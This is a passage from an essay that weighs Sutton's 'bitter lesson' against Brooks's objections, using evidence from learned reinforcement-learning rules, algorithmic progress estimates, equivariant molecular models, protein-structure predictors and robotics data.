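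Other training objectives depend less on hand-chosen alterations to the pictures. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He et al., 2021) hid 75 percent of the squares in each picture and trained a network to fill them in. After further training with labels, the network scored 84.9 percent on ImageNet when the first stage had also used random crops, and 84.0 percent when it had used no other alterations besides the hiding. People still had to choose how much to hide, and the right amount depends on the type of data. The language model BERT had trained by filling in only 15 percent of its text, but neighbouring parts of a picture are so alike that hiding 15 percent would make the task too easy.

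DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion unlabeled images, so it didn't need a list of categories. But Meta's researchers chose its training objectives and how to alter the images. They also selected those images from a pool of roughly 17 billion, using automatic methods they designed to give a balanced variety.

Levine would like to replace such choices with a single objective that suits any domain. In this proposal, a robot spends its spare time imagining outcomes it could bring about and practising how to achieve them. To do that well, it would have to learn how its actions affect the world, and nobody would have to decide in advance which features of a picture matter. Levine concedes that the reward for reaching a goal might count as a manually designed objective, though it may be possible to derive such an objective from a more general principle.

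## Does the human work of designing learning methods count against the lesson?

Even a vision network that learns without labels depends on people to choose its design, training objective and data. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, argues that any comparison between the methods Sutton favors and older ones should include this work.

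### What Brooks counts

In four of his six objections, Brooks argues that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in different places. People built convolution into vision networks, so the networks didn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. For most problems, people also had to find a suitable network and a way of training it. Engineers who design special chips to run trained networks efficiently have to work out which shortcuts leave the results unchanged, and a new kind of network may need a new chip.

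The fourth objection is about data. A network trained for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says no human would make this mistake, because people know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The colour a camera records depends on the light, though, and the network had no equivalent of colour constancy, people's ability to correct for lighting. A big enough training set might teach the network to do this, but Brooks considers assembling and labelling that set "just as much building knowledge in" as programming a colour-correction step, and he calls it sleight of hand to pretend otherwise.

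His other two objections are about the resources that learning requires. Networks could need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and only very large companies could pay for the computation. Brooks also did not expect computation to keep getting cheaper. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was increasing from one year to twenty. Since about 2006, faster chips had also needed more power. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

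Brooks concludes that researchers should consider all the resources a solution uses, including human ingenuity, as well as its carbon emissions. He writes that every success so far has needed a lot of ingenuity and that Sutton counts only one kind of it.

Some parts of Brooks's argument have held up better than others. He predicted that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation if it had to learn the assumption that convolution builds in. But Google's largest Vision Transformer, which keeps only a weak version of that assumption, took less computation to train than its convolutional rival.

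His doubts about hardware are harder to assess. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by his colleague Josh You, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. So computation has not run out. But these figures measure how much computing power companies bought, whereas Sutton's argument is about its price. If computation per dollar still doubled every 18 months, that would account for a factor of about 1.6 in the 3.3-fold annual growth. The remaining factor of 2.1 would have come from higher spending, which cannot double every year for long.

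Sutton still relies on the trend that Brooks questioned. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts, the same figure Brooks gave for the brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because the memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton answered that doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years, so anything that runs on 2,000 watts now should eventually run on 20.

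### Does Sutton's answer meet the objection?

Sutton agrees that people have to design learning methods, and thinks researchers should be doing this. One of his own designs is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them. The network loses the variety of its random start as training goes on. Continual backpropagation keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful. People designed the whole method, but they didn't build in any knowledge of chess, speech or photographs.

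This reply helps against the charge that Sutton ignores human ingenuity, but does little against the charge that he leaves it out when comparing how much work each approach takes. Suppose that a learning method takes 100 person-years to invent and then one more for each domain, while a hand-built system takes ten for each domain. For five domains, the hand-built systems take less work, at 50 person-years against 105. For 100 domains, they take 1,000 against 200. The general method takes less work overall if people can reuse it often enough, and if adapting it to each new domain really does take little work.

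Brooks's third objection is in effect a doubt about the second condition. In 2019 he could reasonably say that most problems needed their own network design. Since then the Transformer has spread from text to pictures and chess, so people do less of this design work for each new problem. The work of supplying data has fallen less evenly, because a program can generate Go games by playing itself, but people still have to label X-rays. This comparison leaves out computation, which Brooks would also count.

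Sutton's side also counts human work in some cases. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital mentioned that several self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulators, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulation. He suspected that they had repeatedly tested the car on real roads and fixed the simulator by hand. Brooks makes the same argument about networks, but he counts all human work, while Javed objects to work that must be repeated for every new problem.

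I think that distinction is what is left of Sutton's claim after Brooks's objections, and it's a reasonable one.

 It does narrow the essay's advice, from leaving human ingenuity out to spending it where others can reuse it.

Two other replies from the same month took up the argument between Sutton and Brooks. Kat Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, suspected that the two camps wanted different things. Early researchers chose chess because they assumed that a machine would have to think like a person to play it well. They used winning only to measure progress toward intelligence, but programs won by searching, without thinking like a person. Bailey compared this with two Facebook bots that learned to negotiate over a set of items. The researchers wanted the bots to learn coherent English in the process, but they learned to bargain well without it.

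If the aim was to understand human thought, building a chess program that loses might still have been worthwhile research. But this defence doesn't cover all of Sutton's examples. Bailey herself points out that in speech recognition and computer vision the measure and the goal are the same, because people simply want a program that recognises words or objects.

The other reply, Andy Kitchen's *A Meta Lesson*, combined the two positions. In Bailey's summary, Kitchen argued that building systems that learn better ways of learning takes both human ingenuity and massive computation. If such systems worked well enough, they could take over some of the design work that Brooks wanted to count.

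### Automating the design of networks

Researchers had already tried this with network designs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to propose designs for others. Each proposed network learned to classify small pictures, and its accuracy was the reward for the network that designed it. After 12,800 attempts on 800 graphics processors, the best design was about as accurate as the best human designs.

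For each layer, the program chose a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels and one of four numbers of filters. That gives 64 options per layer, or about 10²⁷ possible networks with 15 layers. Zoph and Le had decided in advance that all of them would be convolutional. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random from search spaces like this did about as well as leading search methods. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the people who defined the options.

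Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, proposed automating far more of the design work. In *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, he argued that learned parts of AI systems tend to replace hand-designed ones, and that researchers should expect the design process itself to become learned too. His plan has three parts: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which to learn. He cites evolution as proof that this can work, since it produced human intelligence without a designer. But evolution also used an enormous amount of trial and error, and nobody knows how much of that a computer could skip.

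A small experiment shows what work is left for people. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, evolved networks of 70 neurons that could learn a new task from rewards alone. In each trial, a network saw two signals, each either 0 or 1, and had to answer 0 or 1. There are 16 possible tasks of this kind. Miconi used 14 for evolution and held back the other two, which were deciding whether the signals were the same and deciding whether they were different.

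Each network had a lifetime of 400 trials at one task, during which its connections changed in response to reward. Evolution adjusted the starting weights and how easily each connection could change, so that later networks learned better. Before evolution, the networks learned little in a lifetime. After 1,000 generations of 500 networks each, they could learn the task that Miconi had held back. Evolution had found settings that let a network learn well, but Miconi had supplied the basic rule by which connections change, the family of tasks and the evolutionary procedure.

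### A learning rule that a machine discovered

The most successful attempt so far to automate the design of learning rules is DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). People designed earlier rules, such as temporal-difference learning, by trial and error. DiscoRL replaces the equations in those rules with a neural network called the meta-network.

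An agent playing a game outputs some predictions and a probability for each possible action. In most reinforcement learning, people decide what the agent predicts, such as total future reward. DiscoRL's agents also make extra predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the action probabilities and the predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Each setting of the meta-network's weights is therefore a different learning rule, and the search explores these settings.

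The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents, each in its own game, learn from the same meta-network. The program measures how well they do and calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents learn better from it. After many rounds, the result is a rule that people can use to train new agents in new games.

DeepMind discovered a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Disco57 also did well on two sets of games that had played no part in its discovery, which suggests that the rule didn't suit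 only the games it came from. DeepMind then added those sets to the training games and discovered a stronger rule, Disco103, which it tested on three further environments, including the dungeon game NetHack.

Oh and colleagues found that the rule improved as they added more games, more varied games and more experience. They also found that some of the extra predictions had come to give information about upcoming events, such as large rewards, that people hadn't told the agents to predict.

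So computation can do some of the inventing that Brooks attributed to people. But his objection still applies to the system that found the rule. DeepMind's researchers chose the meta-network's inputs and outputs, the networks the agents used, the method for improving the rule, and the goal of earning more reward. They also needed several new techniques to make the calculation practical with hundreds of agents running at once, and other people had designed all 103 games.

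The games may matter a lot. In an earlier project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues learned a rule entirely in toy environments. It transferred to Atari, but they describe the results only as "non-trivial". *GREMLIN* (2026) describes an attempt to learn a rule without human-designed games, using 16 environments generated from random neural networks. The resulting rule beat an untrained meta-network on all 26 test games, so it did learn something from the random environments. But on most games it lost to DQN, the hand-designed method behind DeepMind's Atari system of 2015. The experiment was much smaller than DeepMind's, and longer training might have helped. For now, Clune's third part, generating the environments, looks like the hardest to do without human design.

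People also have to choose among methods of discovery. Shimon Whiteson, who told Sutton in 2019 that the question is which knowledge to build in, now works on this problem. He co-wrote *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which criticizes the "severe lack of comparison" between the available methods.

### How much progress comes from better algorithms?

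Recent evidence from Anthropic would seem to count against the bitter lesson if the lesson meant only that bigger computers produce better AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped to discover the scaling laws for language models, so he has no obvious reason to play down computation. He disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated, though the largest models may have used more.

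Part of the evidence is that models have improved a lot while their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, stayed nearly the same. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137. The gains at constant loss came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which is one of Sutton's favoured methods and also uses a lot of computation. These gains are evidence against relying on bigger pre-training runs alone, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from human ingenuity and how much from computation.

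Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, tried to measure algorithmic progress directly. No single test works for both old and new models, because good models eventually get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore used models that had taken several tests to put many tests on one scale, and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold each year. An earlier study had found a fall of about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times, based on the model that reached each level with the least computation. This estimate partly measures how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody else has already reached, which is probably easier than getting there first.

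These estimates differ greatly once compounded. Over three years, a threefold annual gain from algorithms multiplies to 27, and a sixfold gain to 216. Both are far larger than the factor of 4 that Sutton's historical trend in the price of computation gives over the same period. At Emberson's rate, however, the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 36-fold in three years, which is somewhat more than the lower estimate of the gain from algorithms and much less than the higher one.

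Algorithms and computation are also hard to separate because researchers need computers to find out which ideas work. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 · (research computation)^0.45

With these exponents, doubling the labour makes progress 46 percent faster, and doubling the computation makes it 37 percent faster. The exponents are rough assumptions, but if they are close to correct, a good part of "algorithmic" progress comes from added computation.

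The work need not be done by humans, either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, thanks to AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI accounted for 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have increased the computation it uses for research.

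However, Anthropic writes that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, so Brooks can still count human ingenuity among the resources each new model requires. His argument would weaken if AI took over more of the research, because some of the ingenuity would then come from computation.

### When a better algorithm supports the lesson

Whether this progress counts for or against Sutton depends on how an algorithm's advantage changes as computation grows. Suppose an old method's error falls as C^(−0.20), where C is the amount of computation. Built-in knowledge might improve on this by giving a head start, as if the system had already done a million units of training. A more efficient procedure might get the same result with a tenth of the computation at every scale. A new design might make the curve steeper, so that the error falls as C^(−0.25). The table shows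 how many times more computation the old method would need to match each improvement.

| Computation C | Head start | Constant saving | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| 100 million | 1.01 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 1.00 | 10 | 1,000 |

Sutton expects hand-crafted knowledge to give the head start, which is very valuable at first and nearly worthless later. He asks researchers to look for the steeper curve. Somebody had to be clever to find it, but it helps only people who have a lot of computation.

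A method that reduces the computation needed by a constant factor fits Sutton's argument less well. At his rate, a tenfold reduction is equivalent to about five years of falling computation prices, and the factor is the same at any scale. If most progress came from such methods, ingenuity would be a separate source of progress as important as computation, and Brooks's accounting would be the better guide. Sutton could still recommend these methods if they worked in many domains, but he couldn't say that using more computation was the only thing that mattered.

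The best evidence on language models favours the steeper curve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and took estimates for others from the literature, but together these explained a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, while that of many other innovations grew little.

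*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out one other improvement, a 2022 correction to how developers divided computation between model size and the amount of training text. That, too, was an insight into how to use computation well, and had nothing to do with the content of the text.

People invented the Transformer, so Brooks is right that the success of language models required human ingenuity. But the largest gain came from the kind of ingenuity Sutton recommends, and it would have helped little on 2012's computers. The same pattern might not hold for the progress Kaplan describes, but this is hard to check because companies rarely publish how their newer methods perform at different scales.

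Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a way to measure how much of an apparent gain from better algorithms comes from extra computation. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, an apparent gain of about 3.3 times. But if the company ran the new algorithms with only the 10²⁵ operations it used in 2025, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The difference between the two gains comes from the extra computation. Davidson thinks it is small when companies compare their algorithms every few months, but at the rate in his example it would compound to a factor of about 18 in ten years. He has asked AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

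## When does building in known structure still pay?

Sutton expects built-in knowledge to lose value as computation grows. It should stay useful if it is exactly true, because it then doesn't impose a minimum error. It should also stay useful when data is scarce, because the network then has little chance to learn the same facts itself. The first condition holds for molecules, the second for robots, and both hold partly for proteins.

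### One molecule in many orientations

Chemists simulate a molecule by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces, but the calculation is slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate its results.

Suppose a water molecule lies flat on a table, and the force on one of its hydrogen atoms points east with a strength of 2. If the molecule is turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, its energy stays the same, and the force still has a strength of 2 but now points north. A network whose predictions are guaranteed to behave this way is equivariant to rotation, as convolution is to shifts in a picture. An ordinary network takes the atoms' coordinates as input. Most of these change when the molecule turns, and nothing in the network's design relates the two orientations.

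Designers can build in the rule that rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms. They let the network's units hold vectors (arrows) as well as plain numbers, and allow only operations whose result rotates with the vectors, such as adding two of them or scaling one by an amount that depends on a distance. The predicted forces then rotate correctly even before training. Alternatively, designers can use augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the forces rotated to match. People supply the same fact about physics either way, but a network trained with augmentation learns it only approximately.

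*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) measured how approximate learned rotational symmetry is. On its scale, models with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98 and mostly 1.000, while models that had to learn it scored near 0. Yet one of the low scorers, PET, is also among the most accurate models of atoms available.

### Does the advantage fade with scale?

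Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested the question on simulated solid objects that fall and collide. They generated 400,000 scenes with three to ten objects each. A network received the scene at two moments and had to predict where everything would be at the next. One network was a standard Transformer, and the other was an equivariant design that otherwise resembled it closely. With data practically unlimited and training computation C between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the fitted curves were:

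- Standard: error = 1.03 / C^0.268
- Equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the standard network's error throughout. At 10¹⁸ operations, the standard network would have needed roughly 12 times as much computation to match it. The standard network's curve is slightly steeper, so if both formulas continued to hold, it would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times more than the largest experiment used. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the results fit equally well with the equivariant network always needing less computation by the same factor.

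The saving may also be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues measured it in theoretical operation counts. Training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant network used the hardware inefficiently because it ran many small calculations.

A second experiment held computation fixed and varied the amount of data. The equivariant network's lead grew as data became scarcer. Augmenting the data with rotated copies closed this gap almost completely, provided the standard network went through the data thousands of times. So when data are scarce but computation is plentiful, augmentation can replace built-in symmetry.

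Both networks treated the pieces of a scene as an unordered set and forced each object to keep its shape as it moved, which improved the results substantially. The experiment therefore compares a network with some built-in physics to one with more.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh got a result less favourable to Sutton when they trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. The more symmetry a design could represent, the steeper its curve:

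| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Extra computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | Not built in | 0.14 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Arrows | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles only | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Arrows and more complex shapes | 0.40 | 6 times |

If these curves continue, the gap will grow as computation increases, the opposite of what Sutton predicts for hand-crafted knowledge. The pattern also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. Training on rotated copies stopped the basic network from memorising a small dataset, but its exponent stayed at 0.14.

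The difference is larger than theory can explain. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula gives a steeper curve when a symmetry removes dimensions from the problem. But a molecule of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotation accounts for just three of them, so the formula predicts only a slightly steeper curve. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge this puzzle. The gap may be partly due to other differences between the four networks. GemNet-OC, for instance, considers four atoms at a time, which would help with or without symmetry. But in a cleaner comparison, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised only the complexity of the shapes eSEN could represent, and its curve also became steeper.

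### A strong model without built-in rotation

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scaled up PET, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, to 730 million parameters and trained it on three large collections of materials. On a standard test of finding stable crystals, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, the design with the steepest curve in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. A smaller version, trained on drug-like molecules and similar systems, predicted energies better than eSEN on all seven parts of its test and forces better on five.

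PET needed three times as many passes through the molecular data as eSEN, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two models used about the same total computation in training. For the crystal test, they also averaged PET's predictions over many rotations. This restores some of the symmetry by hand, but it made a significant difference to only one of the measures.

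These two studies can both be right. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic network without built-in symmetry because the plain Transformers they tried became unstable as they grew. PET uses a Transformer within each atom's neighbourhood and benefits from years of refinement. The exponent of 0.14 may therefore reflect a weak design more than the absence of symmetry. But PET's good result at one scale doesn't show how quickly it improves with scale.

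Bigi and colleagues also explain why they left out rotation and kept other symmetries. They estimate how many altered copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry from data, assuming that forces change noticeably when an atom moves 0.1 ångström (a hundred-millionth of a millimetre):

- *Reflection* needs 2 copies, the original and its mirror image.
- *Rotation* needs about 20,000. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 200 square ångströms, and each patch of 0.1 by 0.1 needs its own example.
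- *Renumbering identical atoms* needs 30!, or about 3 × 10³², for a neighbourhood of 30 atoms.

A large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so 20,000 rotated copies are within reach. No dataset could supply the 10³² copies needed to cover every way of numbering the atoms. Nearly all current models, including those people call unconstrained, therefore build in the rule that the numbering doesn't matter. A true symmetry is worth building in when learning it would take more examples than anyone can provide. This test is a better guide than asking whether the knowledge came from people.

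Energy conservation is another constraint that has proved hard to give up. A network can calculate forces from the slope of its predicted energy, which guarantees that a simulation won't create energy from nothing. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster, but Bigi and colleagues found that direct predictions could look equally accurate on test data and still give worse results in simulations. They recommend direct prediction mainly for the first stage of training, before switching to forces calculated from the energy.

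Small violations of symmetry can matter too. Titanium atoms can sit in a cubic arrangement in which all the forces cancel, but this arrangement is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant model leaves the atoms there, while PET's slight asymmetries push them into a different, more stable structure. Someone searching for stable materials might welcome this, but someone studying the cubic form would have to impose the symmetry by hand.

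### Is physics an exception to the lesson?

The physicist Kyle Cranmer called his reply to Sutton "The Bittersweet Lesson". *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument, made in this and related replies, that built-in assumptions remain essential in fields that rest on physics, because symmetries, conservation laws, sparsity and locality are "not heuristics but truths about the world". A grandmaster's rule about king safety is a useful guess, and a program can improve on it by learning when to break it. But a molecule's energy never depends on which way it faces, so there are no exceptions for a model to learn from data.

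This is a good argument for rotation, but the list mixes exact truths with approximate ones. Locality means that distant atoms hardly affect each other, and most models enforce it by ignoring everything beyond a fixed distance. But electrical attraction fades slowly, and two charged molecules still pull on each other well beyond a typical cutoff. Creed and colleagues describe local models that worked well for liquids but failed for vapours and small clusters. If a model's design lets each atom receive information only from its nearest neighbours, more training data can't fix the error. Sutton warns about this kind of built-in knowledge, because the designers took a textbook statement that an effect is usually negligible and built a model in which it is always zero.

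A network can learn a more flexible version of the distance cutoff that designers usually build in. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on raw coordinates, without specifying which atoms interact, and measured how strongly information from one atom influenced another. In the early layers, this influence fell with roughly the square of the distance, as electrical forces do, and dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers usually put the cutoff. In later layers, the range expanded when an atom had few close neighbours. A billion-parameter Transformer was competitive on some measures with a physics-based network trained with the same amount of computation.

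Kreiman and colleagues removed the physics from the network, but their training data still depended on it. The energies and forces that the network learned to predict came from quantum-mechanical calculations, which use equations and approximations that physicists developed over a century. Anyone with enough computers can produce more such examples, which makes molecules unusually well suited to learning. However, a network trained on these calculations also learns their approximations. Creed and colleagues also report that models trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions underestimated how strongly materials resist distortion.

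Choosing examples well can matter more than having many of them. Creed and colleagues cite a set of 400,000 structures, selected for variety, that gave results as good as or better than those from a set 250 times larger. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether built-in physics will keep its advantage at extreme scale.

Some methods fall between the two extremes. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a Transformer trained with an objective that encourages consistent representations of rotated molecules. This worked better than training on rotated copies alone, where larger models did worse than smaller ones. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had less success with a simpler objective of this type. It made better use of limited data but did not change the exponent for computation, and it required about six times as much computation per example.

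### What DeepMind built into AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. At CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test held every two years, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes far more accurately than any rival. People often cite it as a victory for learning over human knowledge. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (Chang, 2024), for example, lists it with AlphaGo Zero as a case of machines "freed from handcrafted features and human biases". Chang's reason is that AlphaFold 2 learned end to end, while its predecessor used hand-made heuristics.

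That is a misunderstanding of "end to end". The phrase means that training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve the final answer. It leaves open how much people put into the parts, and in AlphaFold 2 they put in a great deal. Keivan (2026) lists much of it in a set of talk slides:

- *Evolution.* A search program collects related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would otherwise spoil the fit.
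- *Pairs.* The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, since the shape depends on which ones are close together.
- *Triangles.* It updates each pair by looking at a third amino acid. If A is 4 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart.
- *Rigid pieces.* It describes the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, and works with their relative placement so that turning the whole protein makes no difference.
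- *Chemistry.* Training penalises atoms that overlap. A conventional physics program can then tidy up the result.

The first item alone shows that AlphaFold 2 did not go straight from one sequence to a structure. It learned how to use all this to predict a shape, a procedure nobody had been able to write down. It is a strong example of combining learning with human knowledge in a field where data were scarce. After about fifty years of laboratory work, the public archive of protein structures had fewer than 200,000 entries.

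### AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold

DeepMind removed some of this structure in AlphaFold 3 (2024), which also handles DNA, RNA and drug molecules. Rigid pieces suited to amino acids would have been awkward for a drug. AlphaFold 3 starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into place, without built-in equivariance. It learns about rotation from rotated copies of its training examples. Brehmer and colleagues note that its developers saw no benefit from an equivariant design. But AlphaFold 3 kept the pair table, the triangle updates and the related sequences, though it relies less on the sequences.

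The change led to errors in the predicted structures. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the wrong one can make a drug useless. DeepMind reported that AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4 percent of cases on one test, even though it had received the correct form as input. It also sometimes placed atoms on top of each other. A network can learn most of a rule and still break it sometimes, which matters more in drug design than in classifying photographs.

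*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, went further and dropped the pair table, the triangles and the search for related sequences. Its network consists of standard Transformer layers and learns about rotation from rotated copies. The table compares its largest, 3-billion-parameter version with AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, an earlier system from Meta that keeps the pair table but doesn't search for related sequences. The scores measure how well the overall shape matches, and 1 is a perfect match.

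| | Related sequences | Pair table | CAMEO22 test | CASP14 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold came close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test but fell well short on the harder one. ESMFold, which has the specialised geometry, did no better than SimpleFold on the hard proteins. This suggests that evolutionary information matters more there than the specialised geometry does. SimpleFold's score on CASP14 rose from 0.611 at 100 million parameters to 0.720 at 3 billion, but the last near-doubling in size added only 0.008, even with over four times as many training structures.

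SimpleFold also depends on the specialised systems it is meant to replace. Its largest version trained on about 160,000 experimental structures, less than 2 percent of the total, and nearly 9 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. The triangles and the evolutionary comparisons had shaped most of those predictions, so SimpleFold benefited from them through its training data. Its results leave open how well the same layers would do with the experimental structures alone, which is the question DeepMind faced in 2020.

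SimpleFold also retains other knowledge. A language model trained on protein sequences produces a richer description of each amino acid, and a rule-based chemistry program supplies its typical shape. The network groups atoms by amino acid, and one of its training objectives scores the distances between nearby atoms. SimpleFold fits the prediction by Goldfeder and colleagues that designers will need to know less about proteins, but at least until 2025, leaving out the biology reduced accuracy on hard cases.

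### The robot data gap

Robots have no equivalent of the quantum-mechanics program that can supply millions of correct answers, or of the internet's store of text. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage by calculating how long a person would need to read a large language model's training text. Reading ten trillion words at 200 words a minute without a break would take about 95,000 years. By comparison, Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π0 model in 2024 on roughly 10,000 hours, or 14 months, of robot data.

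Goldberg doubts that the usual substitutes can fill the gap. Simulation has worked well for walking and acrobatics but less well for handling objects, where small errors in modeling friction and contact matter. Videos of people don't record the forces in their hands. People can control robots remotely to produce examples, but eight hours of work yields at most eight hours of data.

Goldberg proposes that engineers first use known geometry, physics and planning methods to build robots good enough for customers to buy. The robots would collect data as they work, and learning could then gradually take over. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, follows this path with machines that sort parcels. He therefore defends hand-crafted knowledge as a way to obtain data. This is compatible with the bitter lesson as long as engineers are willing to replace their modules later, though Sutton worries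 that they usually aren't.

Sergey Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, agrees that robots need real experience, but he wants to train general models on real data from many robots and tasks. His essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) compares simulations and human videos to a spork, which works badly as both a spoon and a fork. People have to decide how a human hand corresponds to a robot's gripper, or which details a simulator should include, and those decisions limit what the robot can learn. Goldberg's plan is open to a similar objection, since a million hours of sorting parcels may teach a robot little about folding shirts.

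Results from 2025 give the general approach some support. Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes absent from its training data, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms with moderate success. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing such chores, and most of the rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web. Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison, with blind, randomised trials, and found that a model with broad prior training needed three to five times less data to learn a new task than one trained from scratch. That reduction is real but small compared with a data gap of 100,000 years.

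The gap is also shrinking. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of data on handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that constant rate, matching Goldberg's figure would still take about 1,600 years. His comparison is only a rough guide, because an hour of robot video and touch isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs.

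### Modules and end-to-end networks in driving

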